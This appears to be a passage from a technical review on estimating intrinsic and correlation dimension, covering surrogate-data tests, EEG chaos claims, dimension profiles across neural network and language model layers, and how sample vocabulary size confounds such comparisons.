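A surrogate keeps the variance of the original and the correlation between values any number of steps apart, since both depend only on the amplitudes. It loses whatever depended on how the waves lined up. The null hypothesis is that the original is linearly correlated noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a new random term. If that is true, then with 39 surrogates, for example, the original has a 2 in 40 chance of giving the highest or lowest of the 40 estimates, which is the customary 5 percent significance level.

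Provenzale and colleagues tried this test on signals they understood. For 4,000 values from Lorenz's model, the dimension estimate levelled off as they added coordinates, but the estimates for ten surrogates did not. They then used a nonlinear random process with bursts of activity that phase randomization visibly destroys. Its estimate was about 2.5, and its ten surrogates averaged 2.65 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The low value came from the spectrum, and the test correctly gave no support for an attractor.

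Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that a signal is linear noise. The process in this example was not linear noise, but the correlation dimension could not detect the difference. A statistic sensitive to the bursts would have correctly rejected the null hypothesis, even though the process is random and has no low-dimensional attractor. A rejection therefore rules out only linear noise. Nonlinear noise can cause a rejection, and so can a signal whose behaviour changes during the recording. Strong regular rhythms also make the comparison hard to interpret. Theiler therefore saw the test as a preliminary check. He wrote that there is no point in estimating the dimension of a signal that cannot be told apart from its surrogates.

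If a signal comes from an attractor, the differences between its successive values should have the same dimension as the values themselves, and several recordings of the same system should together have the same dimension as one. Provenzale and colleagues found that Lorenz's model passed both of these checks. For the nonlinear noise, the estimate for the differences no longer levelled off, and the estimate for five separate runs combined was higher than for a single run, because the runs were independent.

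### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the voltage between electrodes on the scalp, which reflects the combined activity of very many neurons. In 1985, Agnessa Babloyantz and colleagues, including Catherine Nicolis, who also worked on the ice-age estimate, reported evidence of chaos in the EEG of sleeping people. Other groups soon reported low dimensions for EEGs recorded in other states. If these values were correct, a handful of variables would describe the brain's electrical activity, and the dimension might also indicate what a person was doing.

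Most of this evidence came from single channels and the standard algorithm, without surrogates. Theiler and Rapp reanalysed recordings from healthy adults who were resting or doing mental arithmetic in steps of two or seven. An early account of the work covers 220 signals, with 39 surrogates for each signal and six choices of delay coordinates, which gives 52,800 estimates of dimension (220 × 6 × 40, counting the originals).

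In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) concluded that the earlier sign of low dimension was an artifact of autocorrelation in an oversampled signal. Oversampling means measuring much faster than the signal changes. If a rhythm of 10 cycles per second is sampled 500 times a second, each cycle supplies 50 values, and a point's nearest neighbours are mostly the measurements just before and after it. When Theiler and Rapp used a version of the algorithm that was less sensitive to autocorrelation and compared the results with surrogates, they found that linearly filtered noise was the better model. The correlation dimension was also poor at distinguishing rest from mental arithmetic.

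This was strong evidence against the original claim because it came from the same data. But Theiler and Rapp left open the possibility that other nonlinear measures, or analysing several channels at once, would reveal structure they had missed.

Later studies did find nonlinearity. Milan Paluš reported it in normal EEGs in 1996, but he attributed it to factors such as cycles and changes over time, and explicitly not to chaos. In 2001, Ralph Andrzejak and colleagues compared several kinds of recording with surrogates. Signals from healthy volunteers with their eyes open were compatible with linear noise, while recordings from inside the brain during epileptic seizures departed from it most clearly. Simpler dynamics are plausible during a seizure, because large numbers of neurons fire in step. But even for seizures, the comparison with surrogates only rules out linear noise, and the number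 of variables remains unknown.

A dimension estimate can also be useful when it does not measure a true dimension. Grassberger considers EEG dimensions usually misleading, but he notes that the correlation sum at small distances rises during sleep, under narcotic drugs and during seizures, so the effective dimension falls. Some researchers have suggested that it also falls before a seizure and could give a warning, but this remains controversial. These uses do not require an attractor, but the estimate must be compared with simpler measures. Brain waves are slower in deep sleep, and slower waves alone can lower the estimate, so the power spectrum might distinguish the states just as well.

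### The predictions of language models

Researchers have since applied the algorithm to language models. After each token of a text (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each position in the text gives a point with 50,257 coordinates, and the whole text gives a path. These points are the model's outputs, computed from the activations of its last layer.

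*Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2024) measured such paths for 144 books. The average dimension was 6.39 for English, 5.84 for German, 6.81 for Chinese and 7.30 for Japanese, and the paper suggested that natural language may have a common dimension of around 6.5. The measurements left out positions where the model gave one token a probability of 0.5 or more. With those positions included, the slope for *Don Quixote* fell below 2 at small distances, so the common value applies only where the next word is uncertain.

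Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, switched to the logarithms of the probabilities. They obtained a dimension of about 7 for an encyclopedia article on Newton's philosophy with each of six models, and averages of 6.3 to 6.6 over 60 articles. They interpret the dimension as a description of how a text keeps returning to similar states, and so of how complex it is for the model. They do not claim that seven variables govern language. Their claim is more modest than the one about the ice ages, but it still requires the close pairs to be returns. The pairs could also be neighbouring positions, which share almost all of their preceding text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes such correlations over time in language model activations to persistent hidden variables.

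Both papers compare real text with sequences that lack its structure. In the 2024 paper, shuffled words gave a dimension of 13, a GPT-2 with random weights gave 80, and white noise gave more than 100. In the 2025 paper, Du and Tanaka-Ishii also joined three or five successive points into delay vectors, and the slope at small distances stayed about the same. These comparisons show that having so many coordinates is not enough to produce a dimension of 6.5. They cannot distinguish a path that returns near earlier points from one that drifts slowly, because white noise has no correlation over time and shuffling destroys most of the correlation in a text. Neither paper excludes pairs of points that are close in time or uses phase-randomized surrogates.

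Du and Tanaka-Ishii also found that the estimate stabilizes as the text gets longer, up to 150,000 words. This eases concern about sampling error, but coloured noise also gives a stable value. They name a random process that would match language, a generalized random walk with H = 0.15. Its spectrum has α = 1.3, for which Osborne and Provenzale's formula gives a dimension of 6.7.

A simple count nevertheless suggests that the 2024 result is not just drift. For *Don Quixote*, the log-log plot stays linear up to the distance at which about one pair in ten is close. In a text of 150,000 words, only 1.3 percent of pairs are within 1,000 words of each other. So at the upper end of the line, at least 87 percent of the close pairs are real returns, more than 1,000 words apart.

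The 2025 estimates are harder to judge because they use only the closest pairs. The fit runs from the closest ten pairs to about half as many pairs as there are tokens. For an article of 20,000 tokens, it covers the closest 10,000 of 200 million pairs, and the 19,999 pairs of adjacent tokens could in principle supply all of them. This would not happen in the simplest coloured noise, since Theiler showed that such close pairs give the correct slope of m. But a text is less uniform, and a list or a repeated phrase may behave differently. Repeating the fit without pairs that lie within 100 tokens of each other would show whether nearby tokens affect the estimate, and would remove only 1 percent of the pairs. With a slope of 7, the fit also spans less than a factor of three in distance, well short of the factor of ten in the Eckmann-Ruelle bound.

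As with the EEG, the estimated dimension may be useful whatever it measures. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write normal, bland and incoherent answers to twenty prompts, and made repetitive ones by repeating a sentence. The average dimension was 5.04 for normal answers, 4.51 for bland ones, 3.96 for incoherent ones and 3.80 for repetitive ones. Oddly, incoherent answers score lower than normal ones while shuffled words score much higher, so the dimension is hard to treat as a single scale of complexity.

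They also suggest that a low dimension can indicate that a model is hallucinating, or making up facts. The evidence is one article with a long list of little-known theologians. When asked to continue the list, five models with a dimension below 5 invented names, while two with dimensions of 6.68 and 8.49 recalled several real ones. Those two models belong to the same family, Falcon3, and one of the other five also produced two correct names. Seven models and one list are too few to show that dimension can be used to detect hallucination.

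Detecting loops is a better-founded use of dimension estimates, because a looping text actually returns to the same states. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) track the dimension while a model writes and find that it drops sharply when the model starts repeating itself. They confirm the pattern by counting exact repetitions in the text, which requires no geometry.

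In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) use the correlation dimension for its original purpose, to distinguish low-dimensional dynamics from high-dimensional randomness. They report signatures of chaos in the activations of a small reasoning model, including fractal structure that is most pronounced in the last layers. The model always chose its most probable next token, so its output was deterministic regardless of the dimension estimate. But their formula counts all pairs, including consecutive tokens, so a low estimate could still come from activations that drift slowly as the model writes.

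## The rise and fall of estimated dimension across layers

Most studies of neural networks avoid the problem of neighbours in time by taking one point from each input. Researchers run a network on thousands of unrelated images or passages and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of points at every layer. The estimate usually rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Many researchers think the peak marks the stage where the network turns raw input into something more abstract. Schulte and Rügamer object that a layer cannot increase the cloud's dimension, so the rising estimate must reflect something else.

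### The profile

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the dimension of activations in 14 networks that classify photographs. They applied TwoNN separately to 500 photographs from each of seven categories and averaged the results. In the 13 networks from the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120 about 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network, then fell, often to around ten in the output layer. TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so Ansuini and colleagues treat the higher values as lower bounds.

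This rise and fall comes from training. In a VGG network with random weights, the estimate hardly changed from layer to layer. In the trained network, the estimate kept rising after the layers had begun to shrink, so it does not simply follow the number of coordinates. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, the estimate grew in the second half of the network instead of falling.

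The estimated dimension of the last layer before the output was also correlated with accuracy. Estimates from about 2,000 photographs across all categories ranged from about 12 to 25, depending on the network. Networks with lower estimates made fewer mistakes on new photographs, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate and the error rate.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have a similar profile. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) mainly studied transformers for proteins and images in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. They found an early peak in estimated dimension, then a valley and, less consistently, a second peak.

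In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues examined five language models of about seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three text collections, kept the activations at the final position, and estimated their dimension with Gride, using 10,000 points at a time. The estimates were in the tens. In four models the first peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second peak near the end, which was as high as the first only in OLMo.

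Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the peak again in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They used TwoNN instead of Gride, passages of 100 words instead of 20, and six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The peak also persists when researchers vary the diversity of the words in the sample. There is little doubt, then, that the profile is reproducible.

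### The peak as a phase of abstraction

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the first full linguistic analysis of the input. Part of their evidence is that the estimate stayed low in every layer when the words of the text were shuffled into random order. This difference is unlikely to come from the number of neighbours, which they chose separately for real and shuffled text. Of the 15 combinations of model and text collection, six used more neighbours for the shuffled text, six used fewer and three used the same number.

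They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read particular properties off each layer's activations. Around the peak, the probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or identifying which words it contained. They became better at detecting that two neighbouring words had swapped places or that one word did not fit the meaning, and their accuracy on these tasks was at or near its best within the peak. Many things change in the middle of a network, so this coincidence would be weak evidence of a link if the peak were always in the same place. The evidence is stronger because OPT's peak comes about ten layers later, and the changes in its probe results come later too.

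The earlier the peak began, the better the models predicted text, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the starting layer and the prediction error (p = 0.01). A higher peak also went with better predictions, but the correlation between its height and the error was weaker, at −0.46 (p = 0.09). Each of the five models supplied three of the 15 data points, so the points are not independent and both results are less certain than their p-values suggest.

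Meaningful text does not always give a higher estimate than shuffled text. The LessWrong forum post *intrinsic dimension of prompts in llms* reports that shuffling raised the peak in Llama 3, averaged over 2,244 prompts, when each cloud consisted of the 1,024 tokens of a single prompt. Shuffling had lowered the peak when each cloud consisted of the final tokens of many passages. If the peak measured linguistic processing as such, shuffling should have lowered it in both cases.

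Valeriani and colleagues located semantic information in the valley after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues located it in the peak itself. The difference may come from their methods, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged activations over each sequence and looked for meaning by comparing nearest neighbours. Even so, a high or low estimate alone does not show that a layer represents meaning.

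Baroni and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differ only in a conjunction, such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and the same sentence with "that" in place of "and", which nests one clause inside the other. With four clauses, the nested sentences had higher estimated dimension from around the peak onward. To go beyond correlation, Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer in the peak changed the predictions for nested sentences especially often. These layers evidently matter for nested sentences, but removing a layer eliminates everything it does, not just its effect on the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the link between dimension and complexity still lacks a mechanistic explanation.

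### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer accept the measurements but question what they measure. They start from the fact that TwoNN, Gride and the MLE are all meant to estimate the pointwise dimension, the limit of log P(x, r) / log r as the radius r shrinks to zero. All three would converge to it with enough data, because neighbours would get ever closer.

The next premise is that the layers of a network are Lipschitz maps. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

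distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y

for all x and y. The function may stretch distances, but by no more than a factor of L. This holds for matrix multiplication, convolution, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalization, and it remains true when one applies several such functions in a row. The attention operation in transformers is an exception, because its stretching has no upper limit over all conceivable inputs. On any bounded set of inputs it does have one, which is enough for the argument in practice.

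Lipschitz maps cannot raise the pointwise dimension. Take all the points within r of x. The layer sends each of them to within Lr of f(x), so at least as large a share of the outputs lies within Lr of f(x):

P_out(f(x), Lr) ≥ P(x, r).

Now take logarithms and divide by log(Lr), which is negative for small r and so reverses the inequality:

log P_out(f(x), Lr) / log(Lr) ≤ log P(x, r) / (log L + log r).

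As r goes to zero, log r goes to minus infinity and the constant log L becomes negligible. The left side becomes the dimension after the layer, and the right side becomes the dimension before it. The conclusion requires a limit on stretching, since a continuous function without one can fold a line so tightly that it fills a square.

The true dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, yet the estimate rises. A constant error cannot explain this, because an estimate that was always 30 too low would still stay the same or fall whenever the dimension did. The error must change between layers, which makes comparisons between layers unreliable. Researchers who know that their estimates are too low often assume that these comparisons are still sound.

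The usual interpretation fails even if each category of image has its own surface with its own dimension. The proof works around one point at a time, so it applies to every surface separately. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension of single categories in a ResNet, and the estimates still rose.

They show separately how large the errors can be. They drew 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and both TwoNN and the MLE underestimated the dimension by more as it grew. This happens partly because points near the edge of a ball have no neighbours on one side, and in 50 dimensions 92 percent of the ball's volume lies in the outer 5 percent of its radius. But as long as a higher dimension still gives a higher estimate, this shortfall can only flatten the layer profile, not turn a falling dimension into a rising estimate. The case against the profile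 therefore depends on the Lipschitz argument.

### The final position receives new information

The argument applies directly to the image networks, where the cloud contains the complete activations of each layer. It is incomplete for language models, because the theorem requires each layer's cloud to be a function of the cloud before it. The studies keep only the activations at the final position, which also depend on earlier positions through attention.

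Suppose a text has two positions whose activations start as independent random numbers, a at the first position and b at the last. The activations at the last position then have dimension 1. If the next layer copies a to the last position as a second coordinate, the activations there become (b, a) and have dimension 2. The two positions together have dimension 2 both before and after the copy, so the theorem still holds for them jointly.

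Something similar happens at the start of Llama 3. All passages that end in the same token begin with exactly the same activations at the final position, and these activations diverge only as attention brings in information from the preceding words. We would therefore expect the estimated dimension to rise in the early layers, and this would not violate the theorem even if the inputs varied continuously. The theorem also does not rule out a rise in the image transformers that Schulte and Rügamer measured, because they kept a single position from those as well.

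### Vanishing radius and finite samples

The Lipschitz argument also does not limit the dimension measured at the distances an estimator uses. For example, a layer could turn a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, filled evenly with points, into a square by multiplying its width by 1,000. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the dimension is 2 before and after. In the strip, about 2 percent of the points lie within 0.01 of a given point and 4 percent lie within 0.02, so doubling the radius doubles the count, as it does on a line. In the square, the shares are about 0.03 and 0.13 percent, so doubling the radius multiplies the count by four, and the estimated dimension at this scale rises from one to two.

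An estimator detects the width of the strip only if the points are sampled densely enough. With 100 random points, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away, five times the width of the strip, and TwoNN gives about 1. With 10,000 points, the nearest neighbour is typically less than 0.0002 away, and TwoNN gives nearly 2.

Ansuini and colleagues produced the same effect with real images. They changed the brightness of each handwritten digit image by a different random amount, added equally to all its pixels. Adding an independent random quantity cannot lower the dimension of the data, but it stretches the data greatly in one direction, and the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98 percent of them correctly, but its dimension estimates rose in the early layers before falling, which had not happened with the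 original images.

They attribute the rise to the first layers discarding features that are irrelevant to the task, such as overall brightness. Discarding brightness removes a variable, so the true dimension falls or stays the same even though the estimate rises. The rise, which Schulte and Rügamer regard as a contradiction, is therefore expected when measuring a stretched cloud of points at a finite scale. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had already given this reason for estimates that increase with depth, noting that the theory assumes a smooth surface while the estimate comes from a discrete set of points.

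Using a larger sample to reach small enough distances works in two dimensions but is not practical in 20. If N points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, a smaller ball around the centre must have about N^(−1/d) times the full radius to contain one of them.

| Dimension d | Distance to the nearest point, with 10,000 points | Points needed to reduce it to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 of the radius | 100 |
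| 5 | 0.16 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.63 | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

In 20 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is 63 percent of the way to the edge of the cloud, too far to reveal fine structure.

This also weakens the usual check on the scale. Cheng and colleagues tried 16 and 64 neighbours instead of 32, and the profiles barely changed. But in 20 dimensions, going from 16 to 64 neighbours extends the estimator's reach by only 7 percent. Ansuini and colleagues also found stable estimates when they reduced a set of 1,440 images to as few as 90. For a layer with an estimated dimension of 19, that reduction increases the distances between neighbours by about 16 percent. A plateau over such a narrow range gives little information about the cloud's shape at half or a tenth of the distance.

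Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a good estimator's estimate should, at minimum, never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This requirement is right for an estimator meant to recover the limit as the radius goes to zero. It is wrong for describing a point cloud at a chosen scale, because a method that correctly described the strip and the square at a scale of 0.01 would fail it.

### A dimension of zero

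For language models, Schulte and Rügamer prove the stronger result mentioned earlier, that the dimension is zero in every layer because finite texts can produce only a countable set of activations. Each vector x that can occur therefore has some probability c greater than zero. The ball of radius r around x always contains x, so P(x, r) is at least c. For r below 1, the ratio log P(x, r) / log r is then at most log c / log r, which goes to zero as r shrinks because log r goes to minus infinity.

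The ratio approaches this limit extremely slowly as the radius shrinks. Suppose a passage has probability 10⁻³⁰ and no other passage has activations near its own. The ratio is 10 at a radius of 10⁻³, 1 at 10⁻³⁰, and 0.1 at 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is far below the precision with which computers store activations.

Digital images are also finite in number, so one could argue that their dimension is zero too. Schulte and Rügamer reply that light varies continuously and only the recording makes it discrete, whereas words are discrete in themselves. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how one thinks about the inputs, and no measurement of the activations could settle it.

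If the dimension is zero at every layer, the Lipschitz theorem holds trivially for language models, and there is no true profile for a better estimator to recover. The estimates can only describe the point cloud at a particular scale.

To avoid a dimension of zero, one can assume that the countable set lies inside a smooth surface and study the dimension of the surface. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* makes this assumption for every layer. The assumption alone does not determine a dimension, because a model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many activations, and a smooth closed curve can pass through any finite set of points. The activations therefore lie on a one-dimensional surface as well as on a 20-dimensional one. Preferring 20 requires a reason to rule out curves that wind so tightly, which again means choosing a scale.

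### What moves the estimate

Schulte and Rügamer then looked at what does change across layers. They ran Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia on 10,000 Wikipedia passages and averaged Gride over six scales, from the first two neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The activations of different passages moved farther apart across layers. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1 and raised the estimate. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little.

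The estimated dimension rises because the distances grow by similar amounts rather than in proportion. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the ratio is 1.1, which corresponds to a dimension of about 10. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 21, a ratio of 1.05 and a dimension of about 20. Doubling the original distances instead gives 20 and 22, which leaves the ratio at 1.1 and the dimension at about 10.

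Schulte and Rügamer found that the activation vectors get longer from layer to layer, in a pattern that closely matches the growing distances, and they consider this expansion a likely driver of the profile. Expansion alone does not explain the profile, because making every vector twice as long doubles every distance and leaves the estimate unchanged. It can only affect the estimate if it is uneven, and they go on to ask whether it favours certain directions. In the convolutional image networks, the estimates rise even though the vectors mostly get shorter with depth.

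They reject two other explanations. The number of coordinates cannot explain the profile in the language models, because it is 4,096 in every layer. In a separate test with 50-dimensional balls, adding coordinates also made little difference to the estimates. The angles between activations do not explain the profile either, because the average cosine similarity varied little between layers within each model. It was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia, where 1 means that vectors point in the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular.

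The closest match was with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. Centre the cloud, let pᵢ be the share of the total variance along the i-th direction, and compute

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If the variance is spread equally over m directions, S is log m, so e^S acts as a count of directions, much like the participation ratio. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, which have a participation ratio of 2, e^S is about 2.4. It is almost exactly 1 for the strip and 2 for the square, although both have the same dimension.

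In the language models, entropy rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in four convolutional networks and three image transformers. They suggest that the profile reflects how variance is distributed over linear directions, which would fit the large distances the estimators use. They show the match by plotting the curves together and do not test whether changing the entropy changes the estimate.

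Earlier results from Ansuini and colleagues show that entropy cannot be the whole explanation. They generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations in the last hidden layer of a VGG network. The Gaussian data therefore had the same variance as the activations in every direction, and the same entropy. TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18 for the real activations, whatever the sample size. Its estimate for the Gaussian data was far higher and kept rising as they added points. They also counted how many directions were needed to capture 90 percent of the variance. This count changed across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, while the rise and fall in the TwoNN estimate appeared only after training.

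The spread of variance could still explain the shape of the profile even if it does not explain the values. To test this, one could replace each layer's activations with Gaussian data of the same covariance and estimate the dimension again, much as Theiler did with phase-randomized surrogates. If the surrogates showed the same rise and fall, the variances alone would be enough to explain it. Otherwise, the profile would depend on curvature, clusters or other structure that the covariance does not capture.

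### The finding without the word dimension

Taken literally, the profile means that the distances to near neighbours are most similar somewhere between the early and middle layers and differ more toward the end. This is a property of the activations at the scale of the sample, which ranges from a few hundred to ten thousand inputs, and it holds for many independently trained networks.

Most of the associations hold even if the estimate does not measure dimension. Training produces the rise and fall across layers, shuffling words flattens it for final tokens, and image networks with a low estimate in the last hidden layer tend to make fewer errors. However, researchers should compare the estimate with simpler predictors of accuracy, including the entropy.

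Dimension estimates do not support claims that depend on counting variables or features. A peak of 100 does not mean that a layer uses 100 variables, and a fall from 100 to 10 does not show that the network has discarded 90 of them. A rise does not show that a layer has created new independent features, since stretching existing directions also raises the estimate. The evidence that the peak is a phase of abstraction has to come from probes and from removing layers, and the dimension estimates do not strengthen it.

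## Nouns, prepositions and the make-up of the sample

A layer profile compares layers using the same set of inputs. Researchers also compare different kinds of input at the same layer, for example to test whether nouns have a higher dimension than prepositions. Each kind of input then needs its own sample, and the samples may differ in more than the property of interest. Osman and colleagues found that one such difference, the number of distinct words in the sample, can reverse the result.

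### A comparison that reverses

Osman and colleagues compared 10,000 passages ending in a noun with 10,000 ending in a preposition. Each passage had three complete sentences followed by an unfinished one. They applied Gride to the activations at the final word, using the distances to each point's 64th and 128th neighbours. In nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, the estimated dimension was substantially higher for nouns. This seems to be because nouns have far more varied meanings than prepositions.

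English has thousands of nouns but only a few dozen prepositions, so the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. Osman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 different words in each sample and 400 passages for each word. This time the prepositions had the higher dimension, although the model, the estimator and the number of points had not changed.

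### Counting neighbours

Activations for the same word in different contexts usually lie closer together than activations for different words, so the activations for a set of nouns form clusters, one for each noun. If N passages are divided equally among n words, each word has m = N/n passages, and each activation has m − 1 others in its cluster.

At scale k, Gride compares neighbours k/2 and k. If the nearest neighbours are always other copies of the same word, there are three cases:

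- If k is less than m, both neighbours are copies of the same word. The estimate describes how one word's activations vary with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If k is at least m but k/2 is less than m, the nearer neighbour is a copy of the same word and the farther one is a different word.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours are different words. The estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to each other, which they call the global regime.

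The switch begins when m = k, at n = N/k words, and ends at n = 2N/k. With 10,000 passages and k = 128, it runs from about 78 words to about 156.

The original noun sample had about 4 passages for each noun, so the 64th neighbour was almost always a different noun. The preposition sample had about 230 passages for each preposition, so even the 128th neighbour could be another occurrence of the same preposition. The original comparison was therefore between differences across nouns and variation within single prepositions.

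Those figures are averages, and some words are much more common than others, but this hardly affects the conclusion. A noun 15 times as common as the average would still have fewer than 64 passages. Most passages that end in a preposition end in a common one, and each common preposition has more than 230 passages.

With 400 passages per word, both samples were in the local regime. The reversed result therefore means a preposition's activations vary in more directions across contexts than a noun's do. That is plausible, because a word like "of" means little without the words around it. It also doesn't contradict the original result, which came from measuring a different thing for each category.

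A fair comparison of the differences between nouns with the differences between prepositions would have to use 43 nouns, to match the number of prepositions. The 43 preposition cluster centres can span at most 42 linear dimensions, whatever the model has learned about prepositions, while the 2,600 noun centres can span up to 2,599 of the 4,096 available.

### Eleven samples and six scales

To isolate the effect, Osman and colleagues built eleven samples, each of 10,000 passages ending in nouns. The samples contained 1, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 different final nouns. The preceding sentences varied freely in every sample. The researchers estimated the dimension of each sample at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512.

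| Scale k | Switch begins (N/k) | Switch ends (2N/k) | Sample inside the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 nouns | 1,250 nouns | 1,000 nouns |
| 32 | 313 | 625 | 500 |
| 64 | 156 | 313 | 250 |
| 128 | 78 | 156 | 100 |
| 256 | 39 | 78 | 50 |
| 512 | 20 | 39 | 25 |

At each scale, the samples with fewer nouns had low estimates in every layer, and those with more nouns had high estimates. A single sample fell between the two groups, and it had fewer nouns at larger scales, as expected from the counting argument, which requires no fitted parameters. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided, with slightly more scatter in the last layer.

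Within the local regime, the estimate fell as the number of nouns grew. Osman and colleagues conjecture that a cluster with more points reveals more of the directions in which a word's activations vary. When k is almost as large as m, the neighbours take up nearly the whole cluster, so the cluster's edge may also lower the estimate, as it does for the correlation sum.

In the global regime, the estimate rose with the number of nouns and then levelled off. At k = 512, at least 99.4 percent of a point's neighbours must come from other nouns in the sample with 2,500 nouns, and at least 99.8 percent in the sample with 5,000. The two samples gave almost identical estimates, which Osman and colleagues take as a sign that 10,000 passages are enough for a stable estimate of how nouns are arranged.

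At k = 128, the estimated dimension falls as vocabulary becomes more varied across the samples with 1, 25 and 50 nouns, but rises across those with 250 or more. Someone who tested only one of these ranges would draw the wrong conclusion about the other, and error bars would not reveal the mistake. Osman and colleagues drew four versions of each sample, with the same nouns but different passages, and the estimates varied so little that the error bars are often invisible.

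The switch began at the same number of nouns with the maximum-likelihood estimator as with Gride, and it appeared at the predicted point in seven models besides Qwen3-8B: Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It also appeared when the final words included verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns. All the text came from English Wikipedia, and Osman and colleagues did not test larger models. But the counting argument does not depend on language or model size, as long as copies of a word form clusters.

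Osman and colleagues advise checking which regime each sample is in and consider samples in the same regime directly comparable. But their own samples of 25 and 50 nouns give different estimates at k = 128, even though both are in the local regime. This suggests that a comparison between two categories should match the number of different words and the number of passages per word, as theirs did for nouns and prepositions.

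### Clusters that loosen in the late layers

The counting argument is conclusive only when k is at least m. Some of the k neighbours must then be different words, because there are not enough copies of the same word. If k is less than m, the neighbours could all be copies of the same word, but only if the copies lie closest together.

Osman and colleagues tested this with the same-word fraction, the share of a point's nearest m − 1 neighbours that are copies of its own word. This fraction would be 1 if the clusters were perfectly separate and about 1/n if words had no effect on position. It was close to 1 for every sample in the early and middle layers, but it declined in the late layers, to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the samples with the most nouns. That is still about a thousand times the fraction expected by chance, but most of the neighbours were now copies of other words. A late-layer estimate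 can therefore mix the two regimes even when k is less than m.

This loosening also gave the layer profile a second, sharper peak near the end of the network. Only the samples inside the switch had this peak, which Osman and colleagues call an artifact of the transition between regimes.

A small calculation suggests how such a peak could arise. In d dimensions, doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d). Suppose the 64th neighbour is at distance 10 and belongs to the same word, while the 128th belongs to a different word. If a gap between clusters puts the 128th neighbour at distance 12, the estimated dimension is about 4. If the clusters loosen and that distance falls to 10.5, the estimate rises to about 14. The estimate more than triples because the gap has closed, even though variation within each word has gained no new directions.

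Baroni and colleagues also found late second peaks in ordinary text, when they ran OLMo, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 on Wikipedia passages that could end in any kind of word. The same artifact might contribute to these peaks, but word frequencies vary so much in ordinary text that only some words would be inside the switch at any one scale. With TwoNN, which they used, those are the words that end exactly two passages. Repeating the measurement on passages that all end in different words would show whether the second peak remains.

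Osman and colleagues believe that the peak in the middle layers is real. It appeared at all six scales and in both regimes, so the number of different final words cannot be its cause. They describe this as a "fractal-like" structure, with the same profile inside the cluster of one word and across the whole set of nouns. The agreement between the two regimes is good evidence for this. The agreement between scales is weaker evidence because the scales cover only a narrow range of distances. Schulte and Rügamer's objection still stands, however, because a change in how variance is spread across directions could produce a peak in both regimes.

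### Other comparisons between kinds of words

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), which used a different geometric measure, had already reported that dimension increased across layers for closed classes, such as prepositions, and changed little for open classes, such as nouns. Dimension grew less in categories that contained more distinct words.

The confound could directly affect a later comparison by Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026), in *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*. They analysed words from English web texts in BERT and GPT-2, and found that open-class words had higher dimension than short function words. They interpret this as a sign that rich meaning and a central place in the sentence shape the embedding space. But a larger vocabulary can produce a difference in the same direction. Osman and colleagues point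 out that the study mentions the difference in diversity but does not vary it separately. The study's linear measures of dimension would not necessarily avoid the problem, because a few dozen tight clusters spread mainly along the few dozen directions between their centres.

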